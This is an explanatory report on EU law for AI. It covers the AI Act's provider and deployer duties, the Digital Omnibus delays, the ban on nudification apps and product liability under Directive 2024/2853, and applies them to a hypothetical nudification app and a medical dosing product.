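The best reason to make standards compulsory is that voluntary ones work mainly on companies willing to follow them. The app's provider in the image case makes money from the abuse, so guidance will not change its behaviour. A law also protects careful companies from being undercut by careless ones. The World Benchmarking Alliance's 2026 benchmark showed that the voluntary record on AI is poor. The equality committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) has called for stronger regulation to protect women and girls from biased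 AI and technology-facilitated violence.

Defenders of voluntary standards argue that they can be updated faster than law. The EU adopted its directive in 2024, but companies need not comply until 2029, by which time the AI products that lawmakers had in mind may be obsolete. The OECD can revise its guidance without waiting for 27 national parliaments to act. Compulsory rules also cost money, and large companies tend to pass the work on to small suppliers by requesting information from them. The 2026 revision of the directive cites a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden".

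The point about speed is partly right, though the EU's postponements account for two of the five years. But it is a stronger argument against detailed rules than against binding ones. A law can require a company to test for foreseeable misuse and act on the results, and leave the choice of tests to guidance that experts update every year. The directive already works partly like this. It lists kinds of measure, such as action plans and contractual assurances, but which ones are appropriate depends on the harm and the company. The European Commission is due to publish practical guidelines by July 2027.

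Companies can choose the least demanding of many voluntary standards. The Working Group counts over 1,000 AI-related standards and more than 50 governance initiatives. Voluntary cooperation also tends to attract companies that are already engaged. For example, the Council of Europe (2026) signed a cooperation agreement on human rights and AI with Microsoft, which ranks first in Ranking Digital Rights' index.

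A size threshold makes sense for general due diligence, which is expensive and suits companies with many suppliers, but much less sense for a product that is dangerous in itself. Five people could run the app in the image case, so a law meant to protect the classmate has to cover that type of product whatever the company's size.

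## How the EU AI Act divides responsibility

Under the EU AI Act, a company's duties depend mainly on what it does with an AI system, so a five-person app developer can have the same duties as a multinational. The Act binds companies directly, without the need for national laws. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also applies the Act to providers outside the EU that put systems on the EU market, so the app's provider in the image case could not avoid the Act by moving its office abroad.

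The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, delaying some of its most important duties and adding a ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

### Who has which duties

The Act's two main roles are the *provider*, which puts a system or model on the market under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses a system in its work. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many kinds of product. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations.

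The Act's strictest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as *high-risk*. These generally include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is also generally high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

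| Role | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack | As above |
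| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Manage risks, test and document the system, design it for human oversight, complete a conformity assessment before sale, correct faults | December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, stop using it and report the problem if it appears dangerous | As above |
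| Certain deployers of Annex III systems (Article 27) | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | December 2027 |

Regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider then has two weeks to notify the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Article 53 requires providers of smaller general-purpose models to document them, but not to make them safe.

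A company cannot avoid these duties by offering its model only inside its own product. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* cites recital 97, under which selling the product also counts as putting the model on the market.

The rights assessment in Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to due diligence under the Guiding Principles. The deployer has to describe how it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect and what harm those people might suffer. It also has to plan who will oversee the system and how to respond if the harm happens, including how people can complain. It then notifies the regulator of the results.

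Few deployers have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer with a biased hiring tool. It also does not cover a hospital that uses an AI dosing product, because the duty applies only to Annex III uses and a dosing product is high-risk under Annex I. Under the Omnibus, deployers can reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and the AI Office has to produce a template for them.

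### When another company becomes the provider

Article 25 deals with companies that take over or change somebody else's system. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
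- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that is already on the market, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk

An AI system's purpose can change without any technical change to the system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot to filter job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has only written instructions for the chatbot.

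The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. This departs from the Guiding Principles, under which one company's involvement in a harm does not cancel another's. The original provider must still cooperate with the new one. Since the Omnibus, this expressly includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. The Omnibus also introduced fines for providers that do not cooperate.

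An original provider can opt out of this cooperation by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. It could put this prohibition in the terms of every product it sells, whether or not it expects customers to comply. The prohibition might discourage some risky uses, but it would also leave customers who ignored it without the information needed to make the system safe.

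Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus extended this duty to suppliers of AI models. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The developer of an open-weight language model therefore seems to need a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on it, including companies it does not know about. The developer could perhaps publish standard terms alongside the weights. The article allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms for tools, services, components and processes, but that provision does not mention models.

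### What counts as a substantial modification

A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the assessment covered. Providers can therefore influence whether a later change counts as substantial by planning for it in the assessment.

Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Suppose a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds video analysis. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, although that could also change who gets an interview.

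In a harder case, one hospital system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set how sensitive its alarms are afterwards. The maker of the rating system retrains it, and its results improve. The alarm system has not changed, but it now receives ratings of a kind its tests did not cover, so it may miss a patient who is getting worse. The combination has become more dangerous, even though neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

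In June 2026 the AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. Around the time of the Omnibus, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Schnurr proposes basing the guidance on whether a change adds functions that create new risks, or significantly affects performance, bias or robustness. The guidance could also classify the kinds of change that matter, such as fine-tuning on different data or reconfiguring filters, and list examples of changes that do and do not qualify, as guidance on medical devices already does.

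These criteria suit the dosing case because they concern how the system behaves. If a clinic fine-tuned an approved dosing product and made it less cautious, the change would count no matter how small the training run was. However, the criteria require a comparison with the system that was originally assessed. General-purpose chatbots have no such assessment, so Schnurr concludes that the framework does not apply to them in the same way.

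### The one-third test for modified models

Article 25 covers changes to systems, but many companies modify models instead. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that this test applies only to downstream companies. When the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result is legally still the same model.

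Those who modify a model often cannot find out how much computation went into training the original. If they cannot estimate it either, they use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Suppose that the original model in the dosing case has 70 billion parameters and that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token:

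- **Original training:** 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- **Threshold:** one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.
- **Fine-tuning:** the start-up uses 100,000 medical conversations of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. That is 300 million tokens, or about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations.

The start-up would have to do more than 16,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Providers' estimates of computation may be off by up to 30%, which is too little to matter here. If the start-up did not know how much computation was used to train the original model, its threshold would be 3.3 × 10²² operations, still about 260 times what it used.

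In this example, the lower threshold is 1/63 of the threshold based on the true figure, so a larger modifier could become a provider simply because the original developer kept its figure secret.

The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A modifier that does reach it has duties only for its modification. It would document its changes and the new data it used, but would not have to document the whole model again.

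The test spares thousands of small companies from regulation when they make harmless changes, but it misses dangerous changes that take little computation. Lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge have seen institutions quickly change the abilities of open-weight models with fairly small datasets and far less than a third of the original computation. The start-up in the example used 0.002% of the original computation to make its model less cautious.

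This leaves a gap in the documentation. The original developer's documents describe the model before the start-up changed it, and Article 53 does not require the start-up to describe the modified model. If the start-up sells a high-risk product, it will have to document the whole system, which closes the gap for that product. The gap remains if someone publishes a modified model and other companies build on it.

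The gap can also widen with each alteration. If five companies modify a model in turn, each using a tenth of the computation used in the original training, together they add half the original amount, yet no single company reaches a third. A modest improvement would be to ask anyone who publishes a modified model to rerun the original developer's published safety tests and report the results. This would cost most modifiers little, and it would have warned the start-up.

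### Open-source releases and private use

The Act imposes fewer duties on free and open-source releases. AI systems released this way fall outside it unless they are high-risk, break one of its bans or come under its transparency rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content. Providers of open-source general-purpose models need not keep the technical documentation or supply the information for downstream companies that Article 53 otherwise requires, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption from Article 53 does not cover models with systemic risk.

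To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that allows people to access, use, change and share the model. A licence that bans all commercial use would not qualify. A narrow ban on sexual images of real people, like the one in the image case, has a stronger case. If that ban disqualified the licence, the developer would face extra paperwork because it had added a safety term, while a developer that allowed every use would be exempt.

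The exemption for open-source models exists because openness already gives the public much of the information. Anyone can examine the weights, but openness reveals less about the model's known failures, which the developer may have found in unpublished tests. Downstream companies need that information most, and an exempt developer can withhold it.

Article 2(10), in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It does not cover people who supply AI to others. However, Schnurr explains that supplying an AI system or model counts as placing it on the market only if it is done in the course of a commercial activity, which can include supplying it for free. The hobbyist in the image case would therefore probably not be a provider, though one who earned money from each download might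 be.

### What the Omnibus delayed

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For products under Annex I, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Articles 25, 26 and 27 are among these rules, so almost none of the Act's requirements for deployers apply yet.

The European Union justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards and to countries that had been slow to set up their authorities. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Commission could have supported the law with guidance and resources but chose to reopen it, relying heavily on discussions with industry. Companies would have struggled to meet requirements without the standards that explain them. Even so, the delay shifts the burden of the late standards from companies to the people the systems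 affect.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A start-up that launches a dosing product in July 2028 could therefore avoid the rules for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. That is a bad incentive for medical software, because a safety improvement may count as a significant change.

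The Commission also has until August 2027 to decide where product safety law already protects people as well as the Act does, and to limit the Act's requirements in those areas. Some of the duties for medical AI may therefore change before they apply.

### The ban on intimate images and the image case

The ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, so consent makes no difference if the person depicted is a child.

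A provider breaks the ban if it puts a system on the market that is intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if it markets a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards, and such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no "significant technical modification". The test for safeguards in the Omnibus recitals is whether they "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such material. This is close to the view that a company's precautions should count only as far as they work.

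The app's provider clearly breaks the ban, however it advertises the app, because its model exists to make such images. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. A small provider with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which it might regard as a cost of doing business unless the regulator also took the app off the market.

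Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make such material. The user who made the picture is not a deployer because this was a private activity, so only other laws apply to them. The ban probably does not cover the hobbyist either, because the upload was not commercial and because the ban covers AI systems, while a file of weights is only a model.

The image developer's position is less certain. If it released only weights, it can argue that it never supplied a system. It can also argue that its model made sexual images only after a significant technical modification, but either argument could fail. The recitals mention open-source releases in discussing how providers should respond to reported misuse, which implies that the ban can cover such releases. And because a hobbyist can fine-tune an image model cheaply, a regulator might not consider the change significant. A developer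 that trained on pornography and released a working image tool without filters would face much greater legal risk, because users would not need to modify the tool.

The Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent, according to *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. It would be especially useful if the guidelines settled how the ban applies to fine-tuned open-weight models.

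A host that only stores the hobbyist's file probably has no duties under the ban, for the same reason that the hobbyist has none. A host that lets visitors run the model in a web browser is much closer to supplying a system. Hosts also have duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that stand-alone nudification apps can fall outside that law.

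Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, a study of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, write that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, while the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours. They want regulators to apply the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and to see due diligence duties placed on app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars. Those duties would cover several companies that the AI Act leaves out.

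Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification has barely begun. On 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too early to judge the law, but before the ban became law, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully defined how national authorities and the AI Office would divide the work.

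### The dosing case

The start-up builds a product on a downloaded model and sells it under its own name, so it is a provider from the beginning, without relying on Article 25. EU medical device law generally requires an independent assessment of software that informs treatment, so the product is almost certainly high-risk. From August 2028 the start-up will have to manage foreseeable risks, correct faults and test the product for accuracy, which should expose the loss of caution.

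If the patient is injured before then, these duties do not apply, and the patient has to rely on medical device law and other rules. For now, the Act requires little of the clinic beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus weakened even that duty, which previously required companies to ensure sufficient knowledge.

From August 2028 the clinic will need to follow the start-up's instructions, assign a trained person with the authority to overrule the system, and keep logs for at least six months. The logs could help the patient show which dose the system recommended. If the start-up designed and assessed its product only for adults and the clinic used it for children, that could count as changing the product's purpose, and the clinic would take on the duties of a provider.

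The developer of the original language model provides a general-purpose model. If its licence is open-source and the model does not pose systemic risk, the developer owes regulators and the public only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Neither would have helped the start-up. The warning that fine-tuning can make the model less cautious is voluntary, at least until August 2028, when the duty to make written agreements with providers of high-risk systems starts.

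The result would differ if the start-up had adapted a finished chatbot instead of a model. Article 25 would then apply because the start-up had changed the chatbot's purpose. From August 2028, the chatbot's provider would have to disclose known ways the chatbot fails, unless the provider had ruled out high-risk uses.

### What an affected person can obtain

Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority under Article 85. The complainant does not have to be the victim, so a charity could report the app without involving the classmate. The authority must consider the complaint, but the complainant cannot use Article 85 to force it to order a particular remedy.

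For some systems, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model, the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole power to enforce the rules. The AI Office can act on individual complaints. If a national authority asks it to investigate, it must reply within four months, but the Omnibus sets no such deadline for answering a member of the public. Both invented cases would normally go to national authorities, because the companies that sell the products did not develop the original models.

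Article 86 also gives people the right to ask a deployer to explain the role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or rights. This right covers most Annex III uses, so a rejected job applicant could use it once the high-risk rules apply. The patient could not, because the dosing product is high-risk under Annex I. The classmate could not use it either, because no deployer made a decision about them.

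A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, may be able to help a victim with evidence. The Omnibus confirms that these bodies can obtain documents they need for their work from the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This help may be more useful than the right to an explanation for a person who suspects discrimination but cannot see how a system works.

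None of these routes leads to compensation, and the classmate would receive none of any fine the app's provider paid. The recitals to the Omnibus preserve people's remedies under national law, including for violations of privacy, dignity and the right to their own image. Approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, but any right to damages has to come from other law. For the patient, the most promising source is the EU's product liability rules, under which a breach of safety requirements can help prove a claim.

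## Who pays under the EU Product Liability Directive

The main EU route to compensation for the patient in the dosing case is the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly includes software and AI systems. Liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

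The new rules cover products that companies first supply in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to include that day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. If the start-up launched its dosing product in November 2026, the old rules apply until it substantially modifies the product, which then counts as a new one.

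### Which countries have passed the law

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's parliament still had no government bill before it on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

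A victim in a country that has not yet passed a law implementing the Directive generally cannot enforce it against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay. Once countries have passed their laws, these should differ little, since governments may make them stricter or looser only where the Directive allows it.

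### What the claimant has to prove

Under Article 10, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. If a defect in the start-up's product injured the patient, the start-up would be liable even if it had hired the best testers available. The recitals justify this by calling liability without fault the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly. Under the Guiding Principles, however, a company may owe less if it was careful.

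A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large, rather than the particular patient, is entitled to expect. Courts consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after sale. Foreseeable use includes understandable mistakes, and a nurse who asks about a child's dose but forgets to give the child's weight has probably made one.

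Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the start-up could not escape liability by printing "check with a doctor" under every answer. Releasing a better version does not in itself prove that the old one was defective, so the start-up can correct its model without conceding the patient's claim.

The Directive sets no acceptable error rate, and every language model makes some errors. Suppose the product recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 questions and pharmacists do so once in 1,000. The start-up will argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The patient will answer that people expect a high level of safety from medical products, and the Directive's recitals support this for devices that sustain life. The start-up's argument is much weaker if the original model would have got the dose right, because then the start-up's own training made the product less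 safe than it could have been.

The recitals would also let a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All copies of a software version are identical, so the first successful claim by a patient could make later claims much easier.

### Software, models and information

Software is a product whether the customer installs it, reaches it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. The recitals treat the provider of an AI system, in the AI Act's sense, as its manufacturer. Software can also be a component of another product, as the language model is in the dosing product, and so can an online service that a product needs to work.

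Information is not a product, and the recitals exclude the content of e-books and media files and the "mere source code" of software. The start-up might therefore argue that it only gave the patient bad information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the 1985 rules, that a newspaper with wrong health advice in one of its columns was not a defective product. The start-up's position is weaker than the newspaper's because the patient's complaint concerns software that produced a dangerous answer when it ran, and under the recitals software can cause damage "through its execution".

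A file of model weights is harder to classify. It does nothing until other software runs it, so a developer could compare it to source code. But the weights determine most of what the model does, and a component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible". Once the start-up builds the weights into its product, they are a component, and whether they would have been a product on their own matters much less.

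### Whom the injured person can sue

| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including anyone who puts their own name on the product | Whenever the product is defective and causes covered damage |
| Maker of a defective component | If the component made the product defective, and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion |
| Importer and authorised representative | If the manufacturer or component maker is based outside the EU |
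| Fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or dispatches goods | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Distributor | If nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
| Online platform on which consumers buy from traders | On the same terms as a distributor, and only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied the product |

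A claimant can sue the manufacturer and the component maker together, and suing an importer does not release the manufacturer from liability. Distributors and platforms are liable only as a last resort.

The rows on imports suit physical goods better than downloads. If a patient in Spain subscribes directly to an American company's app, there may be no importer to sue. There is more likely to be a representative, because EU medical device law requires foreign manufacturers to appoint one.

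The clinic is not on the list unless it counts as a distributor, which it might if it supplied the app to patients for use at home. Even then, it could usually avoid liability by naming the start-up in time. A clinic that fine-tuned a model for its own use would count as a manufacturer, because the term includes anyone who makes a product for their own use. This would probably apply to public hospitals too, since the recitals treat products made for publicly funded services as having an economic character.

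### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. If product safety law has its own test of what is substantial, that test applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

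This test does not depend on computing power. A small amount of fine-tuning that makes a model dangerous can count, even though it would fall far below the one-third threshold the European Commission uses for modified models under the AI Act.

Under the foresight condition, a developer that wrote "someone may adapt this for medical advice" in its risk assessment has arguably foreseen the start-up's change, so the change might not count as substantial. Recital 39 treats a change in a product's risk profile as enough on its own, but a recital cannot override an article.

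The start-up is liable either way, because it develops a product and sells it under its own name. The rule on modification matters more when a company alters a finished system, for example when a hospital group retrains an approved dosing product and sells it to other hospitals. The group can avoid liability by proving the defect lies in a part its modification did not affect. It would struggle to prove this after fine-tuning, which usually adjusts weights throughout the model.

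### The original developer's defences

The developer of the original model can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. Suppose experts put the same 10,000 dosing questions to the original model and a fine-tuned version, and the original gives 20 dangerous answers while the fine-tuned version gives 200. If the fine-tuned version kept the original's 20 dangerous answers and added 180, the chance that any one of them came from the fine-tuning is 90%, and the defence should succeed. If the original had given 150 dangerous answers and the fine-tuned version had kept them all, the chance would be only 25%.

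This defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was within the manufacturer's control. "Control" includes authorising or consenting to someone else's modification, and most open-weight licences expressly allow people to modify the model. Read literally, this would make a developer liable for defects that third parties introduced years later.

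A narrower reading would require consent to a particular modification. Recital 18 gives this reading some support, since under it manufacturers do not consent to an outside component merely by making it technically possible to connect one or by failing to prohibit it. However, the recital concerns components, and a written licence to modify expressly gives permission. The rule on modifiers gives the narrower reading stronger support because it applies only to modifications made outside the original manufacturer's control. If every open licence extended that control to all later changes, the rule would hardly ever apply to an open model.

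On either reading, the licence helps the developer in the image case, because its ban on sexual images of real people is good evidence that the developer did not authorise the hobbyist's variant.

A manufacturer also keeps control while it can supply updates. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a correction but cannot install it on other people's computers. Under Recital 51, which covers security updates, a manufacturer is not liable where installation is beyond its control. By analogy, a developer that promptly published a correction should be fairly safe from liability. A developer that knew of a serious flaw and published nothing would be more exposed, although the Directive creates no general duty to supply updates.

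Two other defences could matter in the dosing case:

- **The design of the finished product.** A component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the product that contains its component. The start-up chose the medical training data and decided how to use the model, so this fits the original developer well.
- **The state of knowledge.** A company is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. This should fail for both companies, because published research had shown that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Countries may remove this defence in some circumstances, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith.

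### Free and open-source releases

Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Germany's law has the same exception. The recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code that anyone can use, change and redistribute. Many open-weight models do not fit this description because the developer withholds the training code or forbids certain uses.

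A volunteer whose licence bans abusive images should in practice still be protected from liability, even though that safety term might seem to remove the exclusion. Supply outside a commercial activity does not count as placing a product on the market, whatever the licence, and a manufacturer that never placed its product on the market or put it into service has a defence. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the release is commercial.

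On a narrow reading, a free release is commercial only if the developer gets something in return. Recital 14 mentions a price, and personal data used for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer that asks people to register before downloading a model would probably stay within the exclusion if it used their email addresses only to send security warnings, but not if it also sent advertisements.

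On a broad reading, a company's free release is commercial whenever it serves the company's business. Under Article 4, supply can be commercial even when nobody pays, and the recitals give the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service does something quite similar.

The broad reading fits Article 4 better, but taken to its limit it would exclude almost no companies, because few give away expensive work without a business reason. A sensible middle position would be to ask whether the free model promotes something the company sells. The Directive would then cover a developer that offers a free model and charges for a hosted version, but not a company that publishes a research model unrelated to its products. Universities and other nonprofits would normally remain outside the Directive. Courts have not yet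 ruled on any of this.

Liability is clearer when a manufacturer builds non-commercial open-source software into a product it sells. Under recital 15, the injured person can sue the manufacturer but not the software's developer. The start-up would therefore have to pay even for a fault that came from a university's model. That is harsh on a small company, but the start-up chose the model and earns money from the product.

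If the original developer released the model commercially, it can be liable as a component maker alongside the start-up. Whether the patient can claim against the developer therefore depends partly on the developer's business model. The patient may be unable to claim against a university that released a model carelessly, but can claim against a more careful company that also sells a hosted version.

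### Getting the evidence

The start-up holds the test results that the patient needs. Once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the start-up to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document. It can also make the start-up present technical material in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents.

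These orders apply to the parties in the case, and national rules decide what others must disclose. A patient who sues only the start-up may therefore have more trouble getting the clinic's logs or the original developer's tests, which is a practical reason to sue the original developer too if there is a reasonable case against it.

The court must presume that a product was defective if any of the following applies:

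- The company does not disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to protect against the kind of damage that the person suffered.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.

Under the recitals, leaving out a logging function that the law requires counts as breaking a safety rule. So where a law requires records, the start-up cannot improve its position by building a product that keeps none. Until August 2028, the relevant safety rules in the dosing case would mainly come from medical device law.

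If a product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. For example, this presumption should apply if the product recommended ten times the right dose and the patient has the symptoms of an overdose.

Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The company can rebut every presumption. These rules stop short of the full shift in the burden of proof that the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommends, because the claimant still has to make a plausible case first. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make this presumption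 easier to use, but Reed Smith questions whether the Directive permits that.

### What damage counts

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except for the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the person uses the data for professional purposes |
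| Pain and suffering that results from covered damage | As far as national law allows |
| Purely financial loss | Not on its own |
| Invasion of privacy, including a data leak | Not on its own |
| Discrimination | Not on its own |
| Losses suffered by a company | No |

National law cannot cap what the company owes for covered damage. The old rules made victims bear the first €500 of property damage, and Januschewsky notes that the new rules remove this threshold.

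Many of the harms people associate with AI are in the lower half of the table. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool has no claim under the Directive, nor does someone whose medical records a chatbot reveals. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which are programs that act on a customer's behalf. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. JPMorgan leaves clients to bear such losses from its agent.

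### Who pays the patient

The dosing case fits the Directive well because it involves a physical injury, a product on the market, an identifiable manufacturer and a defect that tests can reveal. The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

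The start-up owes the patient the full loss even if the clinic's pharmacist should have caught the error, because another person's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. The patient's own negligence can reduce it. The start-up cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to the patient.

If the original developer is also liable, the patient can collect everything from either company, and the one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. Suppose again that the loss is €100,000 and the start-up is bankrupt:

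- **The developer released the model commercially, and the model was already defective.** The patient can recover €100,000 from the developer. Under the OECD's approach, by which each company remedies its own contribution, the start-up's share would be lost.
- **The release was not commercial, or one of the developer's defences succeeds.** Under the Directive the patient recovers nothing, unless the start-up had insurance. Countries may set up compensation schemes for people in this position but do not have to.

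In the second situation the patient would have to turn to the clinic, whose liability depends on the national law of medical negligence.

A small software company, such as an AI model developer, can agree with a business customer that the customer will not seek repayment from it for compensating someone injured by a defect in the software. The agreement does not bind the injured person, who can still sue both companies.

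### Why the image case mostly falls outside

The classmate's main losses are to privacy and dignity, which on their own do not count as damage under the Directive. It also provides only for compensation, so a claim could not get the picture deleted.

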